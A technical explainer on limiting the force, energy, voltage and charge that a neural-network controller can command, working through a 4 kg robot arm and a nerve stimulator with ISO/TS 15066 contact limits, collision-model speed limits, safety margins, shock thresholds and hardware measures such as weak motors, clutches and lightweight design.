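# Limiting the force, energy and voltage that a learned controller can command

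## Commands, actuators and the three places to set a limit

A learned controller is a machine-learning component, usually a neural network, whose outputs drive an actuator. An actuator is a device, such as a motor, valve, coil or electrode, that turns a command into a physical effect. The controller learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error, rather than following rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Although nobody can list in advance every output that a large network will produce, an engineer can often calculate the maximum force, energy or voltage that the machinery around it can deliver, and can then reduce that maximum to a harmless level.

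Suppose a neural network controls a robot arm that works within reach of people. The arm's effective mass, meaning the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact, is 4 kg. If the network produces a bad output while somebody's hand is in the way, the injury depends on the force and energy that reach the hand rather than on the output itself. The same problem arises when a network sets the output of a nerve stimulator, where the hazard is voltage, current or charge.

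| Quantity | Unit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | newton (N) | A push or a pull | Accelerating 4 kg at 5 m/s² takes 20 N |
| Torque | newton-metre (N·m) | Turning effect: force times its distance from the axis | Pushing with 20 N at a tool 0.5 m from the joint takes 10 N·m |
| Energy | joule (J) | Capacity to do work, such as pushing with a force over a distance | 4 kg moving at 0.5 m/s carries 0.5 J |
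| Power | watt (W) | Energy per second | Pushing with 20 N at 0.5 m/s delivers 10 W |
| Voltage | volt (V) | Energy per unit of charge between two points | A 48 V supply gives 48 J to each coulomb |
| Current | ampere (A) | Charge per second | A small stimulator might pass 2 mA |
| Charge | coulomb (C) | Quantity of electricity: current times time | 2 mA for half a millisecond is one microcoulomb |

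### From the network's output to the force at the tool

Most networks that control robots command position, not force. In *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning, Zhang and Deng (2026) found that the policy (the learned controller) outputs a position in nearly all work on imitation learning and on models that combine vision, language and action. It does so 5 to 50 times a second. Hand-tuned feedback loops, each faster than the last, then convert position error into torque and torque into motor current.

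One command on the 4 kg arm shows the conversions, with round numbers for the hardware. The network emits 0.2 for the elbow joint, on a scale from −1 to 1. Software multiplies this by 0.5 radians and adds it to a reference posture, so the target lies 0.1 radians, about six degrees, from that posture. *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, uses the same scheme and the same factor for all 53 joints. A low-level loop then computes a torque τ from the target angle r, the measured angle q and the joint's speed v:

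τ = K(r − q) − Dv

K is the stiffness of a virtual spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and D is a damping term that resists motion. With K at 100 N·m per radian and the elbow at rest in its reference posture, the loop commands 10 N·m. The motor has to supply 0.1 N·m through a 100:1 gearbox. If the motor produces 0.05 N·m per ampere, the drive must hold the current at 2 A, which it does by adjusting the voltage across the windings. With 10 N·m at the joint, a tool half a metre away that presses steadily and at a right angle exerts 20 N.

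Now suppose somebody leans on the arm and pushes the elbow back to −0.2 radians. The network's output is still 0.2 and the target is still 0.1. The error has tripled, so the torque is 30 N·m and the force on the person is 60 N. As Zhang and Deng point out, the low-level loop cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle. Its torque grows with the error until something yields or a limit trips. The network may be slow to respond, because many policies issue targets in batches that cover half a second to two seconds, and ignore new observations until the robot finishes the part of the batch it executes.

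The same position error also produces different torques at different joints. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the network updates its position targets at 50 Hz and the low-level loop computes torque at 8 kHz. The stiffness is 1.4 at the steering fork and 140 at the body joints, so an error of 0.1 radians produces 0.14 N·m at the fork and 14 N·m at the body joints. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the torque rather than the position target as the network's effective output.

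Even a torque command differs from the torque in the motor. The arms of the German manufacturer Franka Robotics accept torque commands at 1 kHz, and the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes these commands as compensated for gravity and friction. The robot adds the torque it needs to hold itself up, so its motors can be working when the command is zero. A moving arm can also do harm under a zero command, because 4 kg moving at 0.5 m/s carries 0.5 J into whatever it hits.

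The force that a torque limit allows depends on the distance from the joint. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives a maximum torque of 87 N·m for the first four joints of the Research 3 arm and 12 N·m for the last three. A single joint exerting 87 N·m produces 174 N at half a metre and 348 N at a quarter of a metre. The commanded torque may change by up to 1,000 N·m per second, so it can rise by 20 N·m within one step of a 50 Hz policy.

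An electrical actuator can also deliver different voltages for the same command. A stimulator that holds its current at 2 mA needs 2 V across a resistance of 1,000 ohms, but 20 V if a dried-out electrode raises the resistance to 10,000 ohms. Set-up mistakes can change the voltage too. Universal Robots warns in *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* that a programming or wiring error can turn a 12 V supply into 24 V and cause fire damage to equipment.

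In some machines, less of the control stack is now hand-tuned. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the lowest network in the company's humanoid has 10 million parameters and outputs joint-level actuator commands at 1 kHz. A designer who relies on slow, smooth position targets from the network and a conventional loop to moderate them may find neither in the next version of the controller.

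### Where a limit can go

An engineer can set a limit at design time by choosing a weaker motor, a lower supply voltage or a narrower range of commands. How much the limit achieves depends on where along the path it applies. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) scales each network output by a quarter of the joint's maximum torque divided by its stiffness. An output of 1 therefore commands a quarter of the maximum torque if the joint is at rest in its default posture. The paper presents this scaling as a way to make position commands respect the torque limits. It helps, but it is not enough alone, because an output of 8 would command twice the maximum, and the person leaning on the elbow increased the torque without any change in the command. *Fiatlux* also clips the torque at each joint's effort limit, replacing any larger value with the limit.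 Neither scaling nor clipping is needed if the motor is too weak to exceed the safe torque.

A safety function acts while the machine runs. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, follows the older standard IEC 61508 in defining a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) shows safety functions as separate from both the control system and the equipment, describes the danger as the "risk of misdirected energy", and gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. On the 4 kg arm, a separate circuit could measure joint speed, then cut motor power and apply the brakes above a threshold, whether the network, the low-level loop or a broken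 sensor caused the speed.

An output monitor sits between the network and the actuator and checks each command before it takes effect. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general form. The main controller proposes a desired input, and the monitor turns it into the actual input, which should stay as close to the proposal as safety allows. The simplest case is clipping to a fixed range, which for a range of −1 to 1 is

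actual = max(−1, min(1, desired))

More elaborate monitors use the machine's speed and position to decide which commands to let through, or hand control to a simpler backup controller. Franka Robotics builds such checks into its control interface. A command that breaks a strict condition, such as the limit on the rate of change of torque, aborts the motion. The robot may also adjust a commanded path that meets every strict condition but breaks a recommended one. A monitor that checks position targets limits force only if its designer has also accounted for stiffness, contact and everything else that determines the force a target produces at the tool.

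These three places overlap. A command range fixed at design time needs software to enforce it, and that software is a simple monitor. A monitor can also be a safety function if engineers make it as reliable as the hazard requires. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which sets the safety rules for machinery, defines a safety function more broadly, as one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. On a plain reading, even a few lines of clipping code meet this definition if they are what keeps the arm from hurting someone, and calling the code a filter does not remove the developer's obligations.

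### Safe states, integrity levels and the order of measures

A safe state is a condition in which the machine's hazard is under control. For many machines this means power off, but an arm without brakes falls when its power is cut. The European regulation requires means to isolate machinery from its energy sources, but lets some circuits stay connected, for example "to hold parts", as long as the manufacturer takes special steps to protect people. It also requires a safe way to dissipate energy that remains in a circuit after the supply is off, since a charged capacitor can still deliver a shock.

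Reaching the safe state takes time. Universal Robots tells its customers to include stopping time in their risk assessment. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s that needs 100 milliseconds to react and brake can travel up to 5 cm before it stops.

An integrity level grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. The testing body TÜV SÜD tested the Franka Research 3 to PL d, Category 3. PL d allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million, and Category 3 means that a single fault does not disable the safety function. Neither rating covers whether the limit is set at a safe value, so a PL d function with a 500 N threshold permits 499 N even where that force is dangerous.

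TR 5469 repeats a three-step order of priority for reducing risk, which the IEC 61508 series recognises as good practice. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. For the arm, this means first choosing a motor that cannot push dangerously hard, then adding a circuit that stops it, and then printing a warning to keep clear. The order makes sense because each later step depends on more things going right during use. A weak motor stays weak on its own, but a protective stop has to detect the problem and respond in time, and a warning works only if somebody reads and remembers it. The European regulation follows the same order, and calls for warnings where risks remain despite safe design and safeguarding.

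The report places functional safety, including the safety functions above, in the protective-device step. It offers no method for using AI in the design or information steps, but this matters little here because a small motor or a low-voltage supply contains no AI. The report also covers conventional safety functions for equipment that an AI system controls, such as the arm, and sorts the possible roles of AI into usage levels. It is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical specification in several parts, was still in preparation in April 2026, when comments closed on the draft of its third part.

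### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee for a learned controller is a statement that holds for every output the network could produce, given a list of assumptions. For the arm, it could be that if assumptions A hold, then F(u) ≤ F_max for every u. Here u is a sequence of network outputs, F(u) is the largest resulting force at the tool, and F_max is the safe limit. The possible sequences include the maximum value held indefinitely, rapid switching between extremes, values that never occurred in training, and no value at all.

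Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor assured when its output is always verifiably safe, regardless of the main controller. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, as long as they check that the proof's assumptions still hold with the new network.

Good behaviour in tests is evidence mainly about the conditions tested. Muraccioli and colleagues took a publicly available policy that moves a seven-joint Kinova arm to a target. It completed ten cycles between two points 200 mm apart without violating any limits. When the team replaced the reference posture from training with the manufacturer's default, the same network drove a joint past its limit, and the robot's built-in protection shut it down. With a monitor that adjusted the torques at every control step, the arm stayed within its limits under the same change.

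The proof depends on assumptions that a real robot may not meet. The same team tried its monitor on a Unitree H1 humanoid. In simulation the monitor eliminated violations of the limits, but on the real robot they fell from 10.04 per second to 0.80 in the better of two versions. The robot's actual mass differed from the official model by more than 8 kg, and the team could only partly correct the model. Delay in estimating outside forces as the feet struck the ground probably contributed as well. Violations of the torque limits fell from 8.97 per second to none, and all the remaining violations were of joint speed limits. The monitor can enforce a torque limit directly because torque is its own output, but to enforce a speed limit it has to predict how the robot will accelerate, which requires the right mass.

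A guarantee for the 4 kg arm must include its assumptions and the parts of the machine it covers. It assumes that the drive never supplies more than its rated current, the brakes hold, the angle sensors are accurate to within a stated error, and each check finishes before the command reaches the drive. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not protect or monitor the end effector, the tool or gripper at the end of the arm. A blade or hot gripper on the 4 kg arm would therefore need a separate analysis, even if the joint limits hold.

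## Working out how much force, energy or voltage is safe

A guarantee for the 4 kg arm needs a value for F_max, which has to be based on what the human body can tolerate, not on the robot's data sheet. The engineer lists the ways the arm could hurt somebody, picks the physical quantity that best predicts each injury, and looks up how much of it people tolerate. The engineer then converts these tolerances into limits the machine can enforce, such as a maximum torque or speed. Most of the difficulty is in this conversion, because it depends on a model of the collision.

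### Impact and clamping

A robot arm can strike a hand that is free to recoil, in which case the force peaks within a fraction of a second. It can also clamp the hand against a table, in which case the force lasts until something stops the arm. The force of a blow depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass, because the motors have little time to add energy. The force of a clamp depends on motor torque. At 1 cm/s, a 4 kg arm has only 0.0002 J of kinetic energy, yet it can crush a finger if its motors can push with several hundred newtons. Protecting against both kinds of contact therefore takes a speed limit as well as a torque limit, because a torque limit does not soften a blow from an arm that is already moving fast.

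People tolerate more force for a short time than for a long one, so the standards set a higher limit for transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, than for quasi-static contact, which is sustained pressure. Both limits apply when a hand is trapped, because clamping usually begins with an impact. The transient limit applies to the initial peak, and the quasi-static limit applies to the force that remains.

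### The limits for each part of the body

Most engineers take their limits from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The figures below appear in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. The specification adopted the same force and pressure limits. The impact column uses the sheet's multiplier of two.

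| Body region | Sustained force (N) | Impact force (N) | Sustained pressure (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | no increase | 110–130 | 150 |
| Face | 65 | no increase | 110 | 75 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 140–210 | 50 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 160–210 | 35 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 | 10 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 210 | 25 |
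| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 300 | 190–220 | 30 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 180–190 | 40 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 | 75 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 220–250 | 50 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 210–220 | 60 |

Although there are values for the head, DGUV wants the workplace laid out to prevent contact with the head, and it allows no contact at all with the eyes or larynx.

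DGUV (2019), a report on pain thresholds, assigns pressure limits to semi-sharp surfaces and force limits to blunt ones. A contact has to satisfy both. The lowest pressure limit for the back of the hand is 190 N/cm², which a sustained push at the force limit of 140 N reaches when the contact area is 0.74 cm². If the arm holds a part with a contact area of 0.2 cm², the permitted force falls to 38 N, even assuming that the pressure spreads evenly. Above 0.74 cm², force is the tighter limit, so a larger area does not raise the permitted force. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² allows twice the speed. By DGUV's rule, this holds only while pressure is the tighter limit, which is not the case for the hand at 1 cm².

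The pressure limits come from a study in Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until the pressure began to hurt. The limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain by that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are intended to prevent even minor injury. The multiplier of two for impacts also comes from the literature. In its slides, Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, separates the values that volunteer studies have verified from those based only on literature.

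ISO noted in 2016 that it expected the values to evolve, but so far they have not. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, absorbed most of the specification, and Zanella and colleagues found that its Annex M keeps the contact limits unchanged. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance rather than requirements. However, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Commission listed the standard as harmonised in September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume conformity with the parts of the Machinery Directive that it covers. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* records that a successor to the specification, devoted to biomechanical thresholds and data, has been in preparation since June 2025.

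### From a force limit to a speed limit

The specification converts a force limit into a speed limit with a simple model of a collision. The arm is a mass m_robot, the body part is a mass m_body, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. The arm arrives at speed v relative to the body part. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that instant the force is at its highest. Momentum is conserved, so the common speed is

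v_common = m_robot × v / (m_robot + m_body)

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the arm had before contact. The difference is in the spring:

E = ½μv², where μ = 1/(1/m_body + 1/m_robot)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores the energy

E = F²/(2k)

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F:

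v = F/√(μk)

According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the specification also assumes that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the result holds without this assumption, because the force peaks before any bounce begins.

For the hand, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give the specification's values as 280 N, 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. With the 4 kg arm:

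- μ = 1/(1/0.6 + 1/4) = 0.52 kg
- E = 280²/(2 × 75,000) = 0.52 J
- v = 280/√(0.52 × 75,000) = 1.4 m/s

At 1.4 m/s the arm carries about 4 J of kinetic energy, but only an eighth of this compresses the hand. The rest remains as motion of the arm and hand. Capping the arm's whole kinetic energy at 0.52 J would limit it to 0.51 m/s, which is unnecessarily slow if the hand can recoil.

The speed in the formula is the relative speed between the person and the arm. If somebody reaches towards the arm at 1 m/s, the arm may move towards them at no more than 0.4 m/s. Somebody who reaches at 1.5 m/s exceeds the limit even if the arm is still.

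A hand resting against a table cannot recoil, so it behaves like a very large mass. The reduced mass is then the full 4 kg, and the permitted speed drops sharply.

| Assumption about the hand | Force limit | Mass of hand in the model | Energy in the hand | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil, brief impact | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 0.52 J | 1.4 m/s |
| Trapped, but the arm retreats at once | 280 N | infinite | 0.52 J | 0.51 m/s |
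| Trapped, but modelled as free | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 0.13 J | 0.71 m/s |
| Trapped, with sustained pressure | 140 N | infinite | 0.13 J | 0.26 m/s |

The third row uses the procedure that Zanella and colleagues criticise. The specification lowers the force limit for a trapped hand but keeps a collision model in which the hand can move away. At 0.71 m/s, the model with an immovable hand predicts a peak of 388 N, almost three times the 140 N limit that the calculation was meant to enforce and well above the 280 N limit for a brief peak. Wherever the arm could trap a hand, 0.26 m/s is the better starting point.

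The arm's mass affects the speed limit much more when the hand is trapped than when it is free. If the mass were 8 kg, the limit for a free hand would fall only from 1.42 to 1.37 m/s, but the limit for a trapped hand would fall from 0.26 to 0.18 m/s. The effective mass is hard to determine, however. The specification approximates it as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the mass of the load. This gives 5.54 kg for a Franka arm, whereas Kirschner and colleagues obtained 2.9 kg from a full dynamic model of the arm's posture and the direction of contact. For a trapped hand, these masses give speed limits of 0.22 and 0.30 m/s. The approximation is cautious in this case, but Zanella and colleagues warn that the true mass can be higher than the approximation in other postures, which makes the calculated speed limit too high.

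A single low speed limit can still allow too much force. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a mode in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. By the model above, the 4 kg arm at that speed presses a trapped hand with a peak force of 137 N, just under the sustained limit. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg would exceed the limit, reaching 217 N.

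Some parts of the body are more sensitive than the hand. Zanella and colleagues calculate a speed limit of about 0.10 m/s for a Franka arm that may hit and clamp a face. A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might touch has to keep to that limit everywhere. They estimate that a robot with reliable information about its surroundings could often move more than ten times faster. That information then becomes part of the safety case, because a robot that mistakes a face for a forearm will apply the wrong limit.

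### How far the model is from measured forces

Kirschner and colleagues tested the model by driving four commercial robots into a fixed measuring device that imitated a trapped hand. They chose speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s, at which the model predicted no more than 280 N. A Techman TM5 produced 427 N at one position and 292 N at another, and a Franka arm produced 289 N and 228 N. Using the more exact mass of 2.9 kg for the Franka arm did not improve the prediction. When the team raised the arm's speed to match, the force reached 413 N. For the back and shoulders, the model overestimated the force by more than 100 N in most tests.

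The team concluded that engineers should not use the formula to estimate dynamic forces on a hand. It omits how quickly the robot senses contact and how far it travels while braking, both of which vary with posture. The formula is still useful for choosing a first speed and for seeing which design change would help most, but engineers have to measure the final value on the finished machine.

Kirschner and colleagues also found that the specification defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. In one place, quasi-static contact means that the body part cannot move, and in another it must also last for an extended time. A hand that the arm traps for a tenth of a second fits the first definition but not the second. One engineer could therefore limit the 4 kg arm to 280 N and another could limit it to 140 N, both citing the specification. It is safer to treat the hand as immovable and require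 both a peak force below 280 N and any remaining force below 140 N.

Experts also disagree about the limits themselves. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report on contact with moving machinery in general, proposes much lower values for every part of the body up to the shoulders:

| Contact | Below the pain limit, however often | At most once a day per person |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 44 N | 120 N |
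| Sustained | 22 N | 43 N |

With a limit of 120 N instead of 280 N, the 4 kg arm could strike a free hand at no more than 0.61 m/s, and with 43 N instead of 140 N it could approach a trapped hand at only 0.08 m/s. ISO has not published the report, and the draft went back to its committee after the vote. The draft is not a substitute for Annex M, but it shows that the 140 N hand limit is a judgement about acceptable pain and injury, and that another ISO committee was prepared to set the sustained limit at less than a third of that.

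An energy limit does not avoid these disputes. Researchers have measured the energy that breaks bone, but Zanella and colleagues point out that most of this evidence comes from cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, and covers severe injuries, not bruises. Pain also depends on how concentrated the energy is, so a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same number of joules with very different results. The 0.52 J figure for the hand is meaningful only with the force limit, stiffness and blunt contact used to derive it.

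### Current, charge and stored electrical energy

Injury from electric shock depends mainly on the current through the body, its duration and its path. IEC 60479-1, the international reference, gives approximate thresholds for mains-frequency current between a hand and the feet. People begin to feel a current at about 0.5 mA. From about 5 mA, their muscles may contract so strongly that they cannot let go. From about 40 mA, a shock lasting several seconds can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping effectively. For a 10-millisecond shock, the fibrillation threshold is nearer 500 mA. Direct current is less dangerous to the heart, with a threshold of about 150 mA for long shocks.

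Ohm's law turns a current threshold into a voltage limit, but the engineer has to assume a resistance for the body. At 1,000 ohms, a 48 V supply drives 48 mA. In a long shock, this would exceed the fibrillation threshold for alternating current but not for direct current. Wet skin lowers the resistance and raises the current. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, accounts for this by limiting extra-low-voltage circuits to 60 V of smooth direct current in dry places where people are unlikely to touch live parts over a large area, and to 15 V elsewhere. An electrode inside the body bypasses the skin. For equipment with a direct connection to the heart, the medical standard IEC 60601-1 limits leakage current in normal use to 10 microamperes, which is 1/4,000 of the 40 mA above.

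A capacitor that is still charged after the supply is off holds the energy

E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance. A 2,000-microfarad capacitor in the arm's motor drive holds 2.3 J at 48 V. At 325 V, the peak of European mains, it holds 106 J. The 0.52 J limit for a blow to the hand has no bearing on either figure, because a joule of electrical energy harms the body in a different way from a joule of impact. The voltage sets how much current flows, and the charge and resistance set how long it lasts. IEC 60204-1 accordingly requires live parts to discharge to 60 V or less within five seconds of disconnection, and exempts components that store 60 microcoulombs or less. The capacitor at 325 V stores 0.65 coulombs, more than ten thousand times the exemption.

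The voltage in the machine can rise above the supply's rated voltage when an arm brakes, because its motors then act as generators. At 1.4 m/s the 4 kg arm carries 3.9 J. If the 2,000-microfarad capacitor absorbed all of this energy, its voltage would rise from 48 to 79 V. Losses would make the rise smaller in practice, but a network that commands sharp stops could still push a nominally 48 V circuit past 60 V.

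Stimulating electrodes need a limit on charge as well as current, because too much charge in each pulse can damage the tissue around the electrode. A common design rule for deep brain stimulation is 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre of electrode per phase, where a phase is one direction of a pulse that flows first one way and then back. A contact with an area of 0.06 cm² may then deliver 1.8 microcoulombs. Robert Shannon proposed a slightly different rule in 1992, in which larger electrodes must use a lower charge density:

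log₁₀(Q/A) = k − log₁₀(Q)

Q is the charge per phase in microcoulombs, A is the area in square centimetres, and k is a constant fitted to animal experiments. Solving for Q gives Q = √(A × 10^k). The limit for the same contact is 1.4 microcoulombs with the cautious value k = 1.5, and 2.1 with k = 1.85. The formula has no term for pulse rate or total duration of stimulation, so it cannot establish on its own that a new pattern of pulses is safe. This especially matters for a learned controller, which may produce patterns that nobody tried in the experiments.

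### Bounding the wrong quantity

Limiting a command does not prevent harm that depends on a different quantity. Suppose the designer of the arm restricts the network's position targets for one joint to between −0.25 and 0.25 radians, and the low-level loop has a stiffness of 200 N·m per radian. If someone's hand blocks the joint at −0.25 radians while the target is 0.25, both angles are within the permitted range, but the error is 0.5 radians and the loop commands 100 N·m. The arm presses on the hand with 200 N if the hand is half a metre from the joint, and with 400 N if it is a quarter of a metre away. Both forces exceed the sustained limit of 140 N.

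The designer can work backwards from the force instead. At half a metre, 140 N corresponds to 70 N·m, so the target may be at most 0.35 radians from the measured angle. At a quarter of a metre, it corresponds to 35 N·m, so the target may be at most 0.175 radians away. Limiting the target alone cannot keep the force within 140 N, because the torque grows with the gap between the target and the measured angle. Limiting the torque directly is simpler, and the limit remains valid if the stiffness later changes.

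The blocked joint creates a second hazard because the loop's virtual spring could release ½ × 200 × 0.5² = 25 J. If the hand slips free and the motor can supply the torque, the loop accelerates the arm towards its target. With the 4 kg half a metre from the joint and no damping, the arm would reach 3.5 m/s, two and a half times the limit for striking a free hand. A speed check would not have detected this hazard beforehand because the arm was stationary. Some control methods cap the virtual spring's energy in real time to prevent this.

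A designer could make the same mistake with a stimulator by limiting the current to 2 mA but letting the network choose the length of each phase. A phase of 0.5 ms delivers up to 1 µC, which is acceptable on the 0.06 cm² contact. A phase of 1 ms can deliver 2 µC, or 33 µC/cm², which exceeds the 30 µC/cm² rule even though the current is still within its limit.

### Subtracting the margins

The limits so far apply to what reaches the person. The threshold at which the machine reacts has to be lower, because sensors are inexact, the reaction takes time and the force or speed may overshoot before it falls. Take a hand trapped half a metre from the joint, with a sustained limit of 140 N, and assume:

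- the force estimate can be wrong by 10 N;
- the arm takes 20 milliseconds to react;
- the force overshoots by 10 per cent.

As on the Franka arm, the torque can rise by 1,000 N·m per second, which is 2,000 N per second at half a metre from the joint. The force can therefore grow by 40 N during the delay. Allowing for the overshoot reduces 140 N to 127 N, and subtracting 40 N and 10 N leaves a threshold of 77 N. If the hand is only a quarter of a metre from the joint, the force rises twice as fast and the threshold drops to 37 N, or about 9 N·m at the joint. The designer therefore has to use the shortest distance at which the arm could trap somebody.

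The speed limit needs the same treatment, plus an allowance for errors in the collision model. In the worst result from Kirschner and colleagues, the force was 427 N where the model allowed 280 N, which suggests dividing the speed by about 1.5. For a trapped hand, this reduces 0.26 m/s to 0.17 m/s. If the speed can overshoot by 5 per cent, the measurement can be wrong by 0.01 m/s, and the arm can accelerate at 2 m/s² for 20 milliseconds before it reacts, the threshold becomes 0.11 m/s. The factor of 1.5 comes from a few tests on other robots, so it is provisional until somebody measures this arm.

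If the arm takes 100 milliseconds to respond, the force half a metre from the joint can rise by 200 N in that time. No threshold, however low, would then keep the force below 140 N, so the designer would have to fit a weaker motor or limit how fast the torque can rise.

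## Limits built into the hardware and the command range

Limits fixed before operation are strongest when they follow from the physics of the machine. For example, if a motor is too weak to press on a hand with more than 140 N, the designer doesn't have to allow for delay and overshoot, only for the tolerances of the motor and its supply. Limits are weaker the more they depend on parts that wear, settings that somebody can change and software that has to run correctly.

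### Motors, gears and power supplies

The arm's elbow motor produces 0.05 N·m per ampere, which its 100:1 gearbox raises to 5 N·m at the joint, ignoring friction. If the windings have a resistance of 2 ohms and something blocks the joint, a 48 V supply can drive 24 A through them. The joint then exerts 120 N·m, or 480 N on a hand trapped a quarter of a metre from the joint. The rated torque on the motor's data sheet may be much lower, but that is the torque the motor can sustain without overheating, and the higher torque can injure someone in less than a second.

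The supply voltage also bounds speed, because a turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. When the two voltages match, the motor stops accelerating. At 48 V this motor reaches 960 radians per second, which moves a point half a metre from the joint at 4.8 m/s. A 14 V supply lowers both bounds:

- The highest speed is 14/0.05 = 280 radians per second at the motor, 2.8 at the joint, and 1.4 m/s half a metre away.
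- The highest torque on a blocked joint is 14/2 × 5 = 35 N·m, or 140 N a quarter of a metre away.

With this supply, the motor cannot make the arm exceed the speed limit for striking a free hand, or the sustained force limit for a hand trapped a quarter of a metre from the joint. If the hand is lying against a table, a lower speed limit of 0.26 m/s applies. A 2.6 V supply would keep the arm within that limit too, but the motor would then produce only 6.5 N·m, which is too little to lift the arm.

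Several things can push the arm past these bounds. A falling arm can turn the motor faster than the supply would. A winding 25 °C colder than the designer assumed has about 10 per cent less resistance, so it draws more current. If the network reverses the full voltage while the joint is turning at top speed, the motor's own voltage adds to the supply, and the torque briefly doubles to 70 N·m. A faulty regulator may pass its higher input voltage to the motor.

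To limit torque effectively, a current limit has to apply to the motor itself, not just to the supply. Most motor drives switch the supply on and off rapidly, which lowers the voltage at the motor and raises the current. A 48 V supply limited to 1 A can still provide 48 W, enough to sustain 4.9 A in a blocked motor with 2-ohm windings. If the motor produces 5 N·m at the joint per amp, that current produces about 25 N·m.

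Gearing can undo the benefit of a small motor. Doubling the gear ratio doubles the torque at the joint and quadruples the inertia that the rotor adds there. At a gear ratio of 100:1, a rotor with an inertia of 0.00002 kg·m² adds 0.8 kg to the effective mass at a point half a metre from the joint, and at 200:1 it adds 3.2 kg.

The arm's weight adds to the motor's torque when the arm pushes downwards. If the 4 kg acts half a metre from a horizontal joint axis, gravity exerts about 20 N·m. Together with a motor limited to 35 N·m, that makes about 55 N·m, or 220 N on a hand a quarter of a metre from the axis. *Design Considerations and Robustness to Parameter Uncertainty in Wire-Wrapped Cam Mechanisms* (2023) recommends the lowest-powered actuators that can do the job, especially to protect against a catastrophic failure of the control system. It proposes balancing mechanisms that carry the robot's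 weight so that weaker motors are enough. Such a mechanism removes the 20 N·m, but a counterweight adds moving mass, and a balancing spring can throw the arm upwards if a linkage breaks.

### Fuses, clutches, valves and stops

Where a weak motor is impractical, an engineer can put a limiting device between the source of energy and the person.

| Device | What it bounds | How it can fail or fall short |
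|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Heating from a lasting overcurrent | A common type may take up to two minutes to open at twice its rated current |
| Slipping clutch | Torque passing from the gearbox to the joint, including torque from the rotor's momentum | Wear, oil and temperature change the slipping point, and plates can stick after months without movement |
| Relief valve | Pressure in a cylinder, and so force: 7 bar on a 2 cm² piston gives 140 N | The valve can jam shut, or pass too little fluid to stop a sudden rise |
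| Mechanical stop | How far a joint can travel | The joint can still press hard anywhere within its travel |

A fuse prevents a wiring fire but is far too slow to protect a hand. A clutch or relief valve works fast enough, but it can seize unnoticed because it never has to act in normal operation. Someone has to make it slip or open regularly and measure the torque or pressure at which it does. A clutch's position also matters, because a clutch at the elbow does not reduce the momentum of the forearm beyond it.

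### Light and elastic structures

The 2024 review *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* describes three ways to reduce collision energy through hardware: compliant links and actuators, soft skin that absorbs energy, and lightweight construction.

Reducing effective mass lowers the force of an impact without slowing the robot. *SAQIEL* (2024), which presents a wire-driven arm, notes that gearboxes and actuators account for much of a manipulator's weight. Moving the motors towards the base and driving the joints through wires takes that weight out of the moving part. The paper cites an earlier tendon-driven arm with seven joints and 1 kg of moving parts. By the collision model used earlier, cutting the running example's effective mass from 4 kg to 1 kg would raise the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.26 to 0.51 m/s, but it would not affect clamping.

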